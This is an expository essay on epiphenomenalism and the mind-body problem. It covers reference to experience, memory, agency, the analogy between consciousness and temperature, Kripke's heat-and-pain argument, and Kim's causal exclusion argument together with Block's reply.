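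The comparison with a zombie does not apply to a belief that contains the pain, because such a belief could not exist without the pain. So an epiphenomenalist can say that someone with a burn has both a belief that consists partly of pain, which acquaintance justifies, and a judgement in the thin sense, which controls speech and writing and would be the same in a zombie. Acquaintance does not justify the judgement. Since judgements of this kind produce philosophy papers, acquaintance plays no part in producing the paper in which a dualist defends it. A conscious reader can still compare the paper's claims with their own experience and find that they fit.

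Yetter-Chappell's solution has a bigger drawback here than Chalmers's. If all conscious thoughts consist of experience, then no conscious thought causes a word, not even a thought that has nothing to do with consciousness. When I say "the tea is ready", my thought about the tea has no part in producing the sentence. She replies that communication still works because the speaker's brain produces both the thought and the sentence, and the sentence causes the listener's brain to produce a matching thought. Each person can therefore count on being understood. She thinks that sentences get their meaning by convention. We treat a sentence as meaningful if, for example, listeners reliably interpret it in a certain way.

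### The two sneeze variables

Before asking whether a thought about experience is justified, we can ask what makes it about experience. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem by imagining that our universe is a computer simulation. Its programmer adds two hidden variables, each with two possible values. Whenever Yudkowsky sneezes, the program sets one variable to its second value and the other to its first. Neither variable affects anything.

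Suppose he wonders, for no reason, whether some variable is set to 1 when he sneezes. Nothing makes this a thought about one of the variables rather than the other, or makes "1" stand for the second value rather than the first, even though the thought seems meaningful.

If I go outside at different times and find it sometimes bright and warm and sometimes dark and cool, I may suppose that something causes the difference and call that cause the Sun. My thought is about the Sun because the Sun causes those sensations. But if experience causes nothing in the brain, we cannot trace our words about experience back to it in this way. Yudkowsky concludes that a brain that talks about epiphenomenal experience is talking nonsense, which is worse than making an unjustified claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bailey's *Zombies, Epiphenomenalism, and Physicalist Theories of Consciousness*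 (2006) also argues that epiphenomenalists cannot refer to their own minds.

An epiphenomenalist might answer that we can refer to an effect by describing its cause, as a deaf person can refer to the thunder that must have followed a flash of lightning. Perhaps "pain" means whatever a certain brain state produces that has no effects of its own. But this description would fit Kirk's currents as well as pain, just as "what a sneeze changes" fits both sneeze variables. To exclude the currents, we would have to say that pain is the product that someone feels, but the question was how a brain could come to use the word "feels" for experience.

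Chalmers denies that reference always needs a causal connection. The phrase "the largest star in the universe" refers to a particular star, even if that star has never affected us. He says a concept needs only a condition that something can satisfy. People also refer to numbers, which do not cause anything. But the star is not a close parallel, because we learned the word "star" from stars that did affect us, and we can build the longer phrase from such words. Chalmers himself says that consciousness is something of a primitive concept, which we cannot define in other terms. He answers that acquaintance secures reference to consciousness, as causation does in other cases. This may explain what a conscious person's thought is about, but the earlier difficulty remains for the marks on paper.

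### Learning the word "red"

Another reply begins with how children learn words for sensations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a child sees red things while adults nearby say "red". Seeing the red things causes one type of brain event and hearing the word causes another. Because the child's brain is sensitive to the correlation between them, the first type of event later leads the child to say "red". According to epiphenomenalism, the first type of event also includes the cause of a certain sensation. So as long as the brain is working normally, a report of a red sensation correctly identifies the kind of sensation that red things usually cause in the speaker. Disease or a slip of the tongue can produce a false report, but this is true on every theory.

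Chalmers distinguishes several concepts that someone might use to think about the same quality:

| Concept | The quality it picks out |
|---|---|
| Community concept | The one that red things typically cause in normal people around me |
| Individual concept | The one that red things typically cause in me |
| Demonstrative concept | Whichever one I am now attending to |
| Pure phenomenal concept | This specific quality, as it is in itself |

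The first two concepts would differ for someone who, without knowing it, had the experience others call green whenever they looked at a tomato. Their individual concept of red would pick out that experience, while their community concept would pick out the one most people have when they look at one.

The learning story explains the first two concepts. It shows how people can use sensation words correctly and consistently without their sensations influencing what they say, and why we can all talk about red experiences even if we cannot compare them. It also explains how I know that my current sensation is the kind I usually get from tomatoes and not from grass.

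Defining "red sensation" as "the sensation that red things usually cause" takes for granted that red things cause sensations. A zombie child would learn the word in the same way and use it just as consistently, but the zombie's term could not refer to the sensation that red things usually cause, because there would be none. The sneeze variables therefore remain a problem for the general word "experience", even if we have solved it for words that distinguish one experience from another. Epiphenomenalists still need the pure concept to say what Mary learns when she leaves her room.

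### Remembering an experience

Most self-knowledge is not about the present moment. Chalmers, for example, remembers the tangy smell of mothballs in a closet from his childhood. If his experience of the smell had no effect on his brain, it did not cause this memory.

Yetter-Chappell gives four conditions for remembering an experience:

1. The person had the original experience.
2. The brain stored information about the brain activity that produced it.
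3. The brain later uses this information to produce a new, similar experience.
4. The new experience is part of the person's act of remembering.

This distinguishes real memories from false ones. Someone who seems to remember being Napoleon may have a vivid experience, but they never had the original experience, and their brain stored no record of it. Rudd objects that such accounts preserve only the appearance of memory. Chalmers says that if remembering an experience requires a causal connection to it, then we "pseudo-remember" our experiences, and nothing important is lost.

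The account does not fully explain, however, how a person knows that the first condition holds. As Pauen pointed out, the stored information would be the same without the experience. Acquaintance does not help, because I am acquainted only with my present experience. The account explains how memories can be accurate, but we can trust them only if we assume that the psychophysical laws held in the past.

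The philosopher Richard Swinburne thinks that the damage extends to all of science. Swinburne (2019), in *The Implausibility of the Causal Closure of the Physical*, restates an argument that he first published in 2011. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. We are justified in believing a scientific theory only if we are justified in believing that it has made successful predictions.
2. For this we have to rely on memories of observations and calculations, and on the testimony of other people.
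3. We trust a memory because we believe that the past experience caused a trace in the brain, which caused the memory. We trust testimony because we believe that the speaker's intention to tell us something caused their words.
4. In both cases, a mental event causes a physical one.
5. Therefore, nobody could be justified in believing a theory on which mental events never cause physical events.

He supports step 3 with examples. If we discovered that someone had a form of aphasia that made them produce streams of words they didn't intend, we would stop treating their words as testimony. We would do the same with a typed message if we discovered that a neuroscientist had been controlling the typist's fingers.

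These examples do not show that experience has to be one of the causes. Suppose a chemist reads a thermometer and writes down the temperature the next day. According to an epiphenomenalist, light from the thermometer affected her brain, and this produced both the experience of seeing the number and the stored trace. What she writes still depends on what the thermometer showed. We have good reason to distrust the words of the person with aphasia because they do not depend in this way on what happened. If a scientist proved that the felt side of seeing played no part in the chemist's record, we would have no reason to reject the record. Intentions need not cause trouble either, as long as the epiphenomenalist counts them as brain states and denies effects only to felt qualities.

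Swinburne's argument is more successful against memories and testimony about experience itself. If the chemist writes that the solution smelled of almonds, her record is evidence that her nose and brain responded in a certain way, but not that she smelled anything. Science can manage without knowing whether she did, but epiphenomenalists need such records as evidence for their psychophysical laws.

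### Is epiphenomenalism compatible with agency?

Baysan, who is not an epiphenomenalist, offers the most general defence against such objections. *Rejecting Epiphobia* identifies at least eight epiphenomenalist positions by combining three distinctions: between all mental states and only some, between all effects and only physical ones, and between mental events and mental properties. Critics tend to target the extreme position, on which no mental state of any kind causes anything. Baysan agrees that this position would deprive us of agency if being an agent requires that our mental states cause our actions, but the milder positions are easier to defend.

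Suppose Hilda touches a hot stove, decides a moment later to run cold water over her hand, and does so. Suppose also that the painfulness of her experience has no effects. Baysan argues that the experience can still help to cause her action through its other properties, as a red brick can break a window although its colour makes no difference. Hilda's beliefs and desires can be causes too. She wants to cool the burn and believes that water will do it, so she is the agent of what she does.

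The same distinction helps explain self-knowledge. Hilda's experience can cause her to know about it even if its painfulness plays no part in causing that knowledge, just as a brick can cause someone to see it without all of its properties affecting them. If an epiphenomenalist insists that we are directly aware of painfulness, Baysan recommends the view that an experience is part of our knowledge of it.

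If an experience is a brain event with a further felt property, Hilda's pain is like the brick and can have effects. If it is a separate, non-physical event, the whole pain is powerless, and only her beliefs and desires are left to move her arm. That may be enough for agency, but some of what she would say about herself would still be false. If someone asks why she is running the tap, she will say it is because her hand hurts so much. Baysan accepts that she would be wrong about this, and replies that people are often wrong about their reasons. They are, but usually we can find this out, for instance when a friend points out that we were jealous. Everybody would make Hilda's mistake every time they acted to relieve a pain, and no friend could notice it.

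Defences of agency and of self-knowledge can also conflict. For Hilda to be an agent, her beliefs and desires have to cause her movements. On Yetter-Chappell's preferred view, beliefs and desires consist entirely of experience, so they cause no movements. She mentions a broader version on which mental states have a physical part as well as an experiential one. Hilda's desire to cool her hand could then cause her to turn on the tap through its physical part. But Yetter-Chappell holds that the experiential part gives people knowledge of their experiences. So even on the broader version, the part of Hilda's mental states that gives her knowledge of her pain does not cause her to reach for the tap.

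## Is consciousness an emergent feature like temperature?

Epiphenomenalists struggle to explain self-knowledge because they think the brain produces experience as something separate from itself. Many scientists and philosophers instead think experience is a real feature of the working brain, much as temperature is a real feature of a gas. A gas does not give off its temperature as a by-product, and temperature is real even though a single molecule doesn't have one. If consciousness is like this, it is not an illusion or a separate by-product with no effects.

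The physicist Sean Carroll, in Mindscape's *Emergence and Layers of Reality*, finds it useful to call consciousness emergent but complains that people who do so are often vague about what they mean. There is less room for vagueness about temperature, because physicists can say what it is in a simple gas.

### How a thermometer detects temperature

Helium is a monatomic gas, which means that its atoms fly about singly. The hotter the gas, the more kinetic energy (energy of motion) the atoms have on average:

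mean kinetic energy per atom = (3/2)kT

Here T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K (27 °C), the mean kinetic energy is 1.5 × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300, or about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A helium atom with that much energy travels at about 1,370 metres per second. Some atoms are faster and some slower, but the temperature depends only on this mean.

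If someone puts a cold thermometer into the gas, helium atoms strike the bulb and on average pass energy to the atoms of the glass. The glass atoms jostle the atoms of the liquid, which expands and climbs the tube. It stops climbing when the glass returns as much energy to the gas as it receives. A physicist could describe all this atom by atom without using the word "temperature", but the thermometer still measures temperature because its reading depends on the average energy of the atoms.

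According to the detection argument, no brain can register experience if experience has no physical effects. The same reasoning would wrongly imply that no thermometer can register temperature, on the grounds that the atoms cause every effect and temperature has none of its own. The mistake is to treat temperature as something that could have been different while the atoms did exactly the same things.

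Reports of pain were useless as evidence for a psychophysical law because we could compare hypotheses that agreed about everything physical but disagreed about pain. We can't do this with temperature, because it is contradictory to say that the helium atoms have a mean kinetic energy of 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules but the gas is not at 300 K. The detection argument therefore fails for any feature that the physical facts determine without further laws.

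This doesn't guarantee that a brain can detect every such feature. We can't measure the temperature of a galaxy whose light never reaches us, for example. To detect its own experience, a brain would have to respond to the particular states that make up that experience, but brains do monitor many of their own states. Philosophers disagree about whether temperature itself causes anything or only the atoms do, but thermometers can measure temperature in either case.

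### Producing a mind and being one

People often say that the brain produces the mind, and they often say that the mind just is the brain at work. Georgiev (2023), in *Causal potency of consciousness in the physical world*, argues that only the second description leaves the mind with any power. He writes Φ for the brain and Ψ for the mind. If the brain produces the mind, then Φ → Ψ, and the two are different things. He then argues as follows for classical physics, in which the present state of a system determines its future:

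1. The equations that govern the brain and its surroundings contain only observable physical quantities, so Ψ does not appear in them.
2. Anyone who solves the equations from a given starting state gets the same result whether or not the brain produces experiences.
3. The effect of experience is the result with experiences minus the result without them.
4. This difference is zero, so experience has no effect.

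Step 1 is causal closure expressed in equations, and the rest is close to the argument that persuades epiphenomenalists. Georgiev takes this argument as a reason to reject the idea that the brain produces the mind. If the mind is instead identical to the brain (Φ = Ψ), the subtraction in step 3 is impossible, because removing the mind would remove the brain. In quantum physics, two runs from the same starting state can have different results. He concludes that a mind produced by a quantum brain might have effects, but only if the theory includes this as a further assumption.

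He counts "the mind emerges from the brain" as another way of saying that the brain produces it. The helium example shows why this is too hasty. The equations for the atoms contain positions and velocities but not T, yet step 3 is impossible here too, because no run could have the same atoms and no temperature. So the proof works only against a mind that could be missing while the brain stayed exactly the same, which is how dualists think of the mind.

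Georgiev calls the production view "functionalism", but most philosophers use that word for a different view, on which a state is a pain because of the job it does. Yates's *Emergence* (2013) explains the idea with mousetraps. A mousetrap is anything that takes in a live mouse and delivers a dead or captive one. A spring trap and a cage trap do this with different parts, and philosophers say that the parts realise the property of being a mousetrap. The spring and the wood do not produce this property as something extra. Similarly, functionalists say that certain brain processes realise pain because bodily damage causes them and they cause wincing, complaining and avoiding the stove. Unlike an identity theorist, who identifies pain with one kind of brain state, a functionalist can allow that an animal with a very different nervous system feels pain too.

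Realisation also avoids an unwelcome consequence that Georgiev accepts. He reasons that the brain consists of the same chemical elements as everything else, so if the brain is the mind, atoms outside brains must be experiences as well. But a feature of an organised whole need not belong to its parts, just as a mousetrap's spring is not itself a mousetrap.

### Weak and strong emergence

Temperature is emergent in a weak sense, but the word also has a much stronger one. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a feature weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the rules that govern the parts, but could in principle be deduced from those rules. A feature is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it even in principle, so connecting it with the parts requires a further law of nature.

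His example of weak emergence comes from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. In the best known, the Game of Life, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. These rules produce gliders, five-cell patterns that move one square diagonally every four steps. Gliders are not written into the rules, but anyone can work out that they will appear by applying the rules by hand on squared paper.

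On Jaegwon Kim's account, which Yates follows, we deduce a feature by first defining it in terms of what it does, then finding something physical that does it and explaining how. Water, for example, is much more cohesive than hydrogen sulphide, a chemically similar compound. To be cohesive is to have parts that attract one another. Because of their shape, water molecules have a slight positive charge at one end and a slight negative charge at the other, so they attract one another and form bonds. Hydrogen sulphide doesn't form these bonds between its molecules, so it boils at about −60 °C, while water boils at 100 °C. Once we have explained why water's molecules attract one another, we don't also need to explain why water is cohesive.

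If cohesiveness were strongly emergent, physicists who knew everything about hydrogen and oxygen atoms would wrongly predict that water is a gas at room temperature. In the 1920s, C. D. Broad believed that chemistry contained features like this. Physicists later explained them, and Yates says this is a large part of why hardly anyone takes Broad's view of chemistry seriously now.

Materialists who compare consciousness to temperature are claiming that it is weakly emergent. But "consciousness emerges from the brain" is a sentence that epiphenomenalists can accept as well:

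| View of experience | Could someone deduce it from the physical facts? | Does it change how the parts behave? |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly emergent, like temperature | Yes | No, the ordinary laws for the parts are enough |
| Strongly emergent, without effects (epiphenomenalism) | No | No |
| Strongly emergent, with effects (interactionism) | No | Yes |

Chalmers thinks that consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence, and leaves open whether it has effects. The labels can mislead, because Yates uses "weak ontological emergence" for the epiphenomenalist's picture, in which a quality depends on further laws but adds no causal powers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, accounts of weak emergence usually treat the connection between a feature and its basis as absolutely necessary, while accounts of strong emergence treat it as depending on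 the laws of nature.

### Creepers and circuits

If consciousness is weakly emergent, materialists may be able to explain why people report it accurately without first settling whether it causes the reports. Suppose a child playing the video game Minecraft believes that a creeper, a monster that blows up buildings, has just destroyed her house in the game. A strict physicalist might say that the electrons in the computer did it all and the creeper did nothing. Her beliefs about creepers are still reliable, and there is no mystery about why. An engineer who understood the hardware and the program could work out from the state of the memory chips where each creeper was and why the house disappeared when it did.

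The same reasoning applies to some mental states. On a functionalist account, remembering that the door is locked means having stored this information and being able to retrieve it. The brain activity that realises the memory also leads to the words "I locked the door", and a brain without the stored information would not tend to produce them. This explains why the report is usually true, even if only particles have causal powers.

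In both cases, it matters that the link between the levels is intelligible. A link is intelligible if we can explain it by spelling out what the higher-level and lower-level descriptions amount to, without adding a law that merely pairs them. The explanation may depend on experiments, as it did with water.

Russellian monism shows that a causal role without such a link is not enough. In a cartoon version of the view, the physical world is a ghost's daydream of moving shapes, which change in just the ways that physicists describe. The ghost's experiences cause everything that happens. But the ghost could picture the shapes that make up one person in colour, and those that make up an exact physical duplicate in grey. Both people would say that tomatoes look red, so their reports would not reveal which of them is made of coloured shapes. Chan's zombie bases raise the same difficulty.

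This seems right about what makes a report good evidence. Someone who understood an intelligible link between brain and experience could use reasoning to rule out the hypothesis that nobody feels anything, just as a physicist can rule out a gas with fast atoms and a low temperature.

A link that nobody can explain does not help in this way, even if it is absolutely necessary. If pain is a certain brain state but nobody can see why, we can't rule out by reasoning alone that someone is in that state and feels nothing. Their complaints would then be equally probable whether or not they were in pain. Identity theorists may have other reasons for their view, such as its simplicity, but they can't use people's reports as evidence.

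The proposal's weak point is that its examples are defined by what they do. A creeper is whatever plays the creeper's role in the game, and a memory, on the functionalist account, is whatever stores and retrieves information. We can explain such things completely by explaining how something plays that role. It is much less clear that we can completely explain the felt pain of a burn this way.

### What Carnot could imagine

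Defenders of the temperature analogy can say that the link between brain and experience seems mysterious only because we know too little. Yudkowsky's *Heat vs. Motion* (2008) uses the example of the French engineer Sadi Carnot, who in 1824 worked out the greatest possible efficiency of a heat engine while believing that heat was a fluid, called caloric, that flowed from hot to cold. If a physicist from the future had told Carnot that where there is heat there is motion, he might have taken this to be a law linking two separate things, in which moving objects create caloric. He could easily have imagined a world in which rubbing one's hands together did not warm them.

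A modern physicist who can derive the behaviour of heat from the motion of atoms can't coherently imagine the same motion without the heat. Perhaps zombies are like Carnot's other world, and we can imagine them only because we don't know enough.

But Yudkowsky adds that explaining how two things could be the same takes much more detailed knowledge than saying that they may be. One reader asked whether a spinning iron flywheel and a heated one, given the same energy, would look the same through an infrared camera, since the atoms of both are moving fast. Another reader answered that the hot wheel would glow more brightly. In the spinning wheel all the atoms go round together, while in the hot one the energy is spread over more than 10²³ different ways in which they can move. So "heat is motion" is not true until someone says which motion. "Consciousness is brain activity" is similarly incomplete,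 since most brain activity goes on without any experience that we know of.

The epiphenomenalist Norman Bacrac rejects the temperature analogy in *Epiphenomenalism Explained*. He accepts that raising the temperature of butter is the same process as increasing the kinetic energy of its atoms, because physicists can prove it mathematically, but he says nobody has any means of proving that consciousness is identical to neural events. The lack of proof is a reason to withhold belief in that identity, but it doesn't show that the identity is false. Nobody in 1824 could have proved that heat was motion either. A critic of the analogy needs a reason to think that more knowledge would not help us prove that consciousness is identical to neural events.

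### Kripke on heat and pain

The American philosopher Saul Kripke offered such a reason in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). He argued that if heat is molecular motion, it could not have been anything else, because nothing could have failed to be itself. Yet it seems that heat might have turned out to be something else. Kripke explained this impression by pointing out that we identify heat by a sensation it causes in us. There might have been creatures who got this sensation from something other than moving molecules, and who felt nothing when molecules moved fast. When we imagine such creatures, we are imagining the sensation of heat without heat, which we mistake for heat without molecular motion.

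Kripke then tries the same explanation on the claim that pain is the stimulation of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. He uses C-fibres as a stand-in for whatever physical state an identity theorist prefers. It seems that C-fibre stimulation might have occurred without pain. To explain this away, we would have to say that we were imagining the stimulation without the feeling of pain. But stimulation without the feeling of pain is stimulation without pain, which is the possibility an identity theorist has to deny. We pick out pain by how it feels, and anything that feels like pain is pain.

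He also puts the point in terms of God creating the world. To create heat, God only has to set molecules moving, even if nobody is there to feel the heat. God has to do more to make creatures that feel the motion as warmth. To create C-fibre stimulation, God only has to make creatures with C-fibres and stimulate those fibres. If God then has to do something more to make the creatures feel the stimulation as pain, and not as a tickle or as nothing at all, pain cannot be the same thing as the stimulation.

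Kripke did not claim to have ruled out every reply. *Heat and Pain Identity Statements and the Imaginability Argument* disputes his contrast between heat and pain. If its criticism is correct, identity theorists no longer have to answer Kripke's argument, though they still need positive reasons for their view.

Type-B materialists more often accept the contrast and explain it by the way we think about pain. The philosopher Brian Loar suggested that we recognise our own brain states directly, without relying on some effect they have on us, so the connection between pain and the brain could seem accidental even if it is not. Yates compares this mistake to Lois Lane's when she thinks that Clark Kent could not be Superman. Lois could discover the truth by watching Clark change in a phone box, but no type-B materialist thinks that a similar discovery would let us deduce a pain from a brain scan.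 The type-B reply protects the identity theory but gives up the comparison with temperature, where anyone who learns the physics can understand the link.

### Structure and dynamics

The philosopher Patricia Churchland used heat to argue against the idea that consciousness poses a special problem. Chalmers replies in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* that physicists have explained how heat makes metals expand, starts fires and passes from one thing to another, but not why it feels hot. They reasonably left the feeling for a future theory of consciousness. A theory of consciousness can't put it off in the same way, because the feeling is part of what it has to explain.

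Chalmers says much the same about life, which materialists also use as a comparison. Vitalists believed that living things needed a special force, but only because they doubted that mere matter could grow, adapt and reproduce. Once biologists had explained how it does these things, nothing about life was left to explain. He concludes that these comparisons rely on cases where everyone already agreed that functions were what needed explaining.

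His general argument has three steps:

1. Physicists describe the world in terms of structure and dynamics: how things are arranged and related, and how this changes over time.
2. From truths about structure and dynamics, we can deduce only further truths about structure and dynamics.
3. Truths about experience are not truths about structure and dynamics.

It follows that nobody could deduce experience from physics. Temperature can be deduced, because an average of kinetic energies is a fact about how atoms move. So can gliders, tornadoes and the cohesiveness of water. A weakly emergent feature may be surprising, but it is still a complicated arrangement or pattern of change. Chalmers thinks that new physics would not help, since even relativity and quantum mechanics introduced only new structures and dynamics.

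A materialist might challenge step 2 by finding something that links physical facts to experience. For example, perhaps physical facts explain how a brain represents the world, and representation explains experience. Chalmers replies that this argument uses "represents" in two senses. If a brain represents a tomato whenever it responds to tomatoes in suitable ways, physics can explain representation, but a zombie would represent tomatoes too, so representation doesn't explain experience. If representing a tomato means having an experience of one, representation explains experience, but physics hasn't explained representation.

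Russellian monists accept the argument and look for experience in the intrinsic nature of matter instead. Illusionists and many functionalists reject step 3, because they think a complete account of what the brain does would leave nothing out. The case for step 3 rests on thought experiments like Mary and the zombies, so the argument will not persuade anyone who already rejects those. Still, the argument shows that anyone who thinks physics could explain experience as it explains temperature has to say that the painful feeling of a burn is itself a matter of arrangement and change.

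### Many motions, one number

Another objection to the analogy is that temperature is a summary of the energies of many atoms. Three atoms with energies of 6, 6 and 6 units have the same mean energy as three with 2, 6 and 10. A litre of helium at room temperature and normal pressure contains about 2.4 × 10²² atoms, and an enormous number of different arrangements have the same temperature. We could also summarise the atoms by subtracting the energy of the one nearest the window from that of the one nearest the door. Critics ask why one summary should be a real feature of the world and the other a mere calculation. If temperature is real only because we find it convenient, then an experience that resembled temperature would also be real only because somebody found it convenient, but a toothache hurts whether or not anyone finds it useful to say so.

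This underestimates temperature. When two bodies touch, energy flows between them until their temperatures are equal, and thermometers made of mercury, alcohol or metal strips all respond to it. No instrument or natural process responds to the difference between the atoms by the door and those by the window. Many arrangements of atoms can share one temperature, but this is not a problem. In a monatomic gas, having a certain temperature is having a certain average kinetic energy, which all these arrangements share.

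When we assign a temperature, we choose how large a region to average over, so a room with a radiator can have one temperature or many. We also choose how few atoms can have a temperature at all. A similar choice would be harder to accept for consciousness. Many slightly different brain states presumably go with the same toothache, so something must determine which states belong together. If a law of nature does this, consciousness is strongly emergent after all. If the states belong together because they play the same role, some creatures, perhaps including lobsters, will have states that play only part of that role. Whether a lobster in a pot is in pain may then depend partly on how we choose to use the word "pain".

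Anthis, who thinks there is no fact about which other things are conscious, would welcome this result. Many people find it hard to believe, because it seems that either there is something it is like to be the lobster or there isn't. But unclear cases do not cast doubt on clear ones. A litre of helium has a temperature even if it is unclear whether three atoms do, and a person with a toothache could be in pain even if there is no definite answer about the lobster.

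### The choice

Someone who compares consciousness to temperature may use "consciousness" to mean a set of functions, such as monitoring one's own states, reporting them and using them to guide action. The comparison is then a good one, because scientists can hope to show in detail how the brain performs these functions, nobody could have the same brain without them, and people's ability to report them is not puzzling. Critics will call this cryptic eliminativism, since a zombie would have all these functions too. To answer them, a functionalist has to show that explaining the functions leaves no feeling to explain. Chalmers finds direct arguments for this surprisingly rare. Illusionists have at least tried to show it by explaining why a feeling seems to be left over.

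Alternatively, "consciousness" may mean the feeling itself, and the claim may be that this feeling is identical to a brain state. This view, called type-B materialism, keeps what most people care about and allows pain to have whatever effects the brain state has. But nobody can derive this identity from the physical facts, unlike the identity between temperature and mean kinetic energy. Chalmers compares asserting it without a derivation to theft as opposed to honest toil. If we instead treat the unexplained connection as a fundamental law, the brain once again produces experience as something distinct from itself.

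Some materialists hope to avoid both options. They accept that we can't explain the feeling now but expect a future theory to make the link as clear as it is for heat. Thomas Nagel suggested in 1974 that we may be in the position of the earliest Greek philosophers, who could not have understood how matter could be energy. Chalmers doubts that this is a separate position. He argues that any future theory will explain functions, assert a connection it can't explain, or add something to physics that goes beyond structure and dynamics. The history of physics shows that people are bad at judging what later theories will make intelligible. But mass and energy are both quantities that physicists define by how things move and interact, so the example gives little idea of how a theory could connect such a quantity to the pain of a burn.

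## If physics does all the work, does anything above it cause anything?

Epiphenomenalism can be a problem for materialists as well as dualists. If a pain is a brain event, it has whatever effects that brain event has. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the problem returns if we distinguish the mental properties of a brain event from its physical ones, as many materialists think we must. For example, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* mentions that both people and sharks get hungry for fish, although their brains are very different. If they have the same hunger, then hunger cannot be identical to one kind of human brain activity. Nonreductive physicalists conclude that mental properties always depend on physical ones but are not identical to them. Jaegwon Kim argued for many years that, on this view, mental properties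 cause nothing.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Suppose that a sharp pain makes someone anxious. Call the pain M and the anxiety M*. The pain depends on a brain state P, and the anxiety depends on a later brain state P*. Kim's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that M causes M*.
2. P* is enough for M*. Anyone whose brain is in state P* is anxious, whatever happened earlier.
3. So M can bring about M* only by bringing about P*.
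4. P is already enough to bring about P*.
5. M and P are different properties.
6. An event does not have two sufficient causes at the same time, unless two independent causes happen to coincide, as when lightning strikes a house just as someone drops a lit match in it.
7. M and P are not independent, because M depends on P.
8. Therefore, P causes P* and M does not.
9. Therefore, M does not cause M* either.

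A printed picture illustrates step 3. A dot-matrix printer can produce the Mona Lisa as a pattern of dots, and anyone who wants to change her smile has to change the dots.

The dualist argument for epiphenomenalism has similar steps, but it requires experience to be non-physical. Kim's argument requires only that mental and physical properties differ, which nonreductive physicalists accept. He thought the conclusion was absurd and that nonreductive physicalists should avoid it by giving up step 5.

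In *The "Supervenience Argument"*, Marras and Yli-Vakkuri set out every premise that Kim needs and find several that he does not state. The one they trust least is that an event is an object's having a property at a time. On this view, if pain (M) and the physical state P are different properties, then having M and having P are different events, which can compete to be the cause of P*. A nonreductive physicalist may instead say that a single event has both properties, so there is only one cause. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri object that Kim's view of events comes close to assuming that nonreductive physicalism is false.

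However, a single event may still produce its effects through only some of its properties. For example, a soprano's note can break a window because of its pitch, not its meaning. So the objection to Kim's account of events does not rule out property epiphenomenalism.

Step 6 is attractive if we think of causing as producing. If P has done everything needed to produce P*, M seems to have nothing left to do. Some philosophers answer that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first, and P* might well not have happened without the pain. Kim replied that there would also have been no hole in the wall without the sound of the gunshot, but the sound did not make the hole. Epiphenomenalists can agree that pain causes behaviour in the sense that the behaviour would not have happened without it, as long as the brain alone produces the behaviour.

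### Draining away

Kim's argument would apply to more than minds. If M causes nothing because it depends on P, then neurons should cause nothing because they depend on the brain's chemistry, and the chemistry should cause nothing because it depends on atoms. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, uses this to attack step 6, since all causal power would then drain down to the lowest level of physics and no virus would cause a fever.

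The problem would be worse if there were no lowest level. Block thought physicists had not settled whether there is one, since the particles they now treat as elementary might have parts, and those parts might have parts, without end. Every property would then depend on properties below it, so by Kim's reasoning each level would lose its causal power to the level below, and nothing would cause anything.

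Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing in court that cancer may never have caused a death, because physicists don't know whether matter has a lowest level. We should reject this defence, because we know that some things cause others even though we don't know whether matter has a lowest level. An argument that makes the existence of causation depend on whether there is a lowest level therefore contains a mistake, which Block thinks is in step 6.

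He compares this with the idea that the world began five seconds ago, with false evidence of a long past. That would also mean that no past cancer killed anyone. But nobody takes that idea seriously, whereas physicists do take seriously the possibility that matter has no lowest level. People who believed that matter was infinitely divisible also had no trouble believing in causes.

Kim had another argument against saying that M and P are both sufficient causes of P*. Suppose P does not occur but everything else stays as much the same as possible. If M is a sufficient cause, it would bring about P* by itself, and a physical event would occur without a physical cause.

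Block answers with the example of Cain strangling Abel. If both had spent the previous ten years eating the same kinds of food made of different individual molecules, their bodies would have consisted mostly of different molecules. The actual molecular movements would not have occurred, but Cain would still have strangled Abel, and Abel would still have died. There would be no gap in the physical causes, because other molecules would have done what the actual ones did. Likewise, if P had not occurred, a slightly different brain state might have realised the same pain and brought about the anxiety. Block admits he isn't sure whether the strangling with different molecules would have been the very same strangling.

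This answers Kim's objection well, since removing P need not leave M to act alone. But the example does not show that pain has effects, because an epiphenomenalist can also say that a slightly different brain state would have produced the same pain, followed by the same anxiety.

### Kim's answer

Kim accepted that matter might have no lowest level, but denied that causal powers drain away. He distinguished levels from orders. Objects of different sizes, such as Socrates, his cells and his molecules, are at different levels, while properties of a single object can be of different orders. Socrates's goodness depends on his honesty and courage, and his pain depends on the state of his brain, but all of these are properties of Socrates. Kim's argument is about competition between properties of the same object, so it does not transfer powers from Socrates to his molecules. A whole can also have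 powers that none of its parts has. For example, a one-kilogram weight can balance a scale in a way that no single atom in it can.

Block replies that this may stop a whole from losing its causal powers to its parts, but it doesn't stop a property from losing its powers to lower-level properties of the same thing. Socrates's pain depends on the neural properties of his brain, which depend on its biochemical properties, which depend on its atomic properties. All of these are properties of Socrates, so his pain can still lose its powers to the atomic properties of his brain.

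Kim's other answer is that many of these properties are not really different from the lower-level ones. To be water is to be composed of H₂O, so water and H₂O cannot be rival causes. Some properties consist in having certain parts, with certain properties, arranged in a certain way, and Kim calls these micro-based properties. If the state of a neuron is a certain arrangement of molecules, then the state causes whatever the arrangement causes, and no causal power drains away to the molecules. Kim therefore keeps step 6 of the argument but denies step 5 for these properties.

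On Block's reading, this preserves the causal power of chemical, biological and neural properties, and partly preserves that of thought. Kim holds that "thinking" means being in whatever state plays a certain role, such as taking in information and guiding action. In people a brain state plays that role and has effects, but there is no further property of thinking that could have effects of its own.

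It does not work for pain, because Kim does not believe that we can define the hurt of a pain by its role. He therefore cannot say that the word "pain" refers to whatever brain state plays that role. The hurt depends on the brain without being identical to any brain state, and step 5 remains true of it. His own argument then implies that the hurt has no effects.

Block doubts that the identities hold even outside the mind, because many properties can have more than one physical make-up. Diamond is a crystal and glass is not, but both are rigid, and a spinning wheel made of either obeys the same law of angular momentum. Being rigid therefore cannot be identical to having the structure of diamond. Temperature likewise has different make-ups in a gas, a solid and a vacuum.

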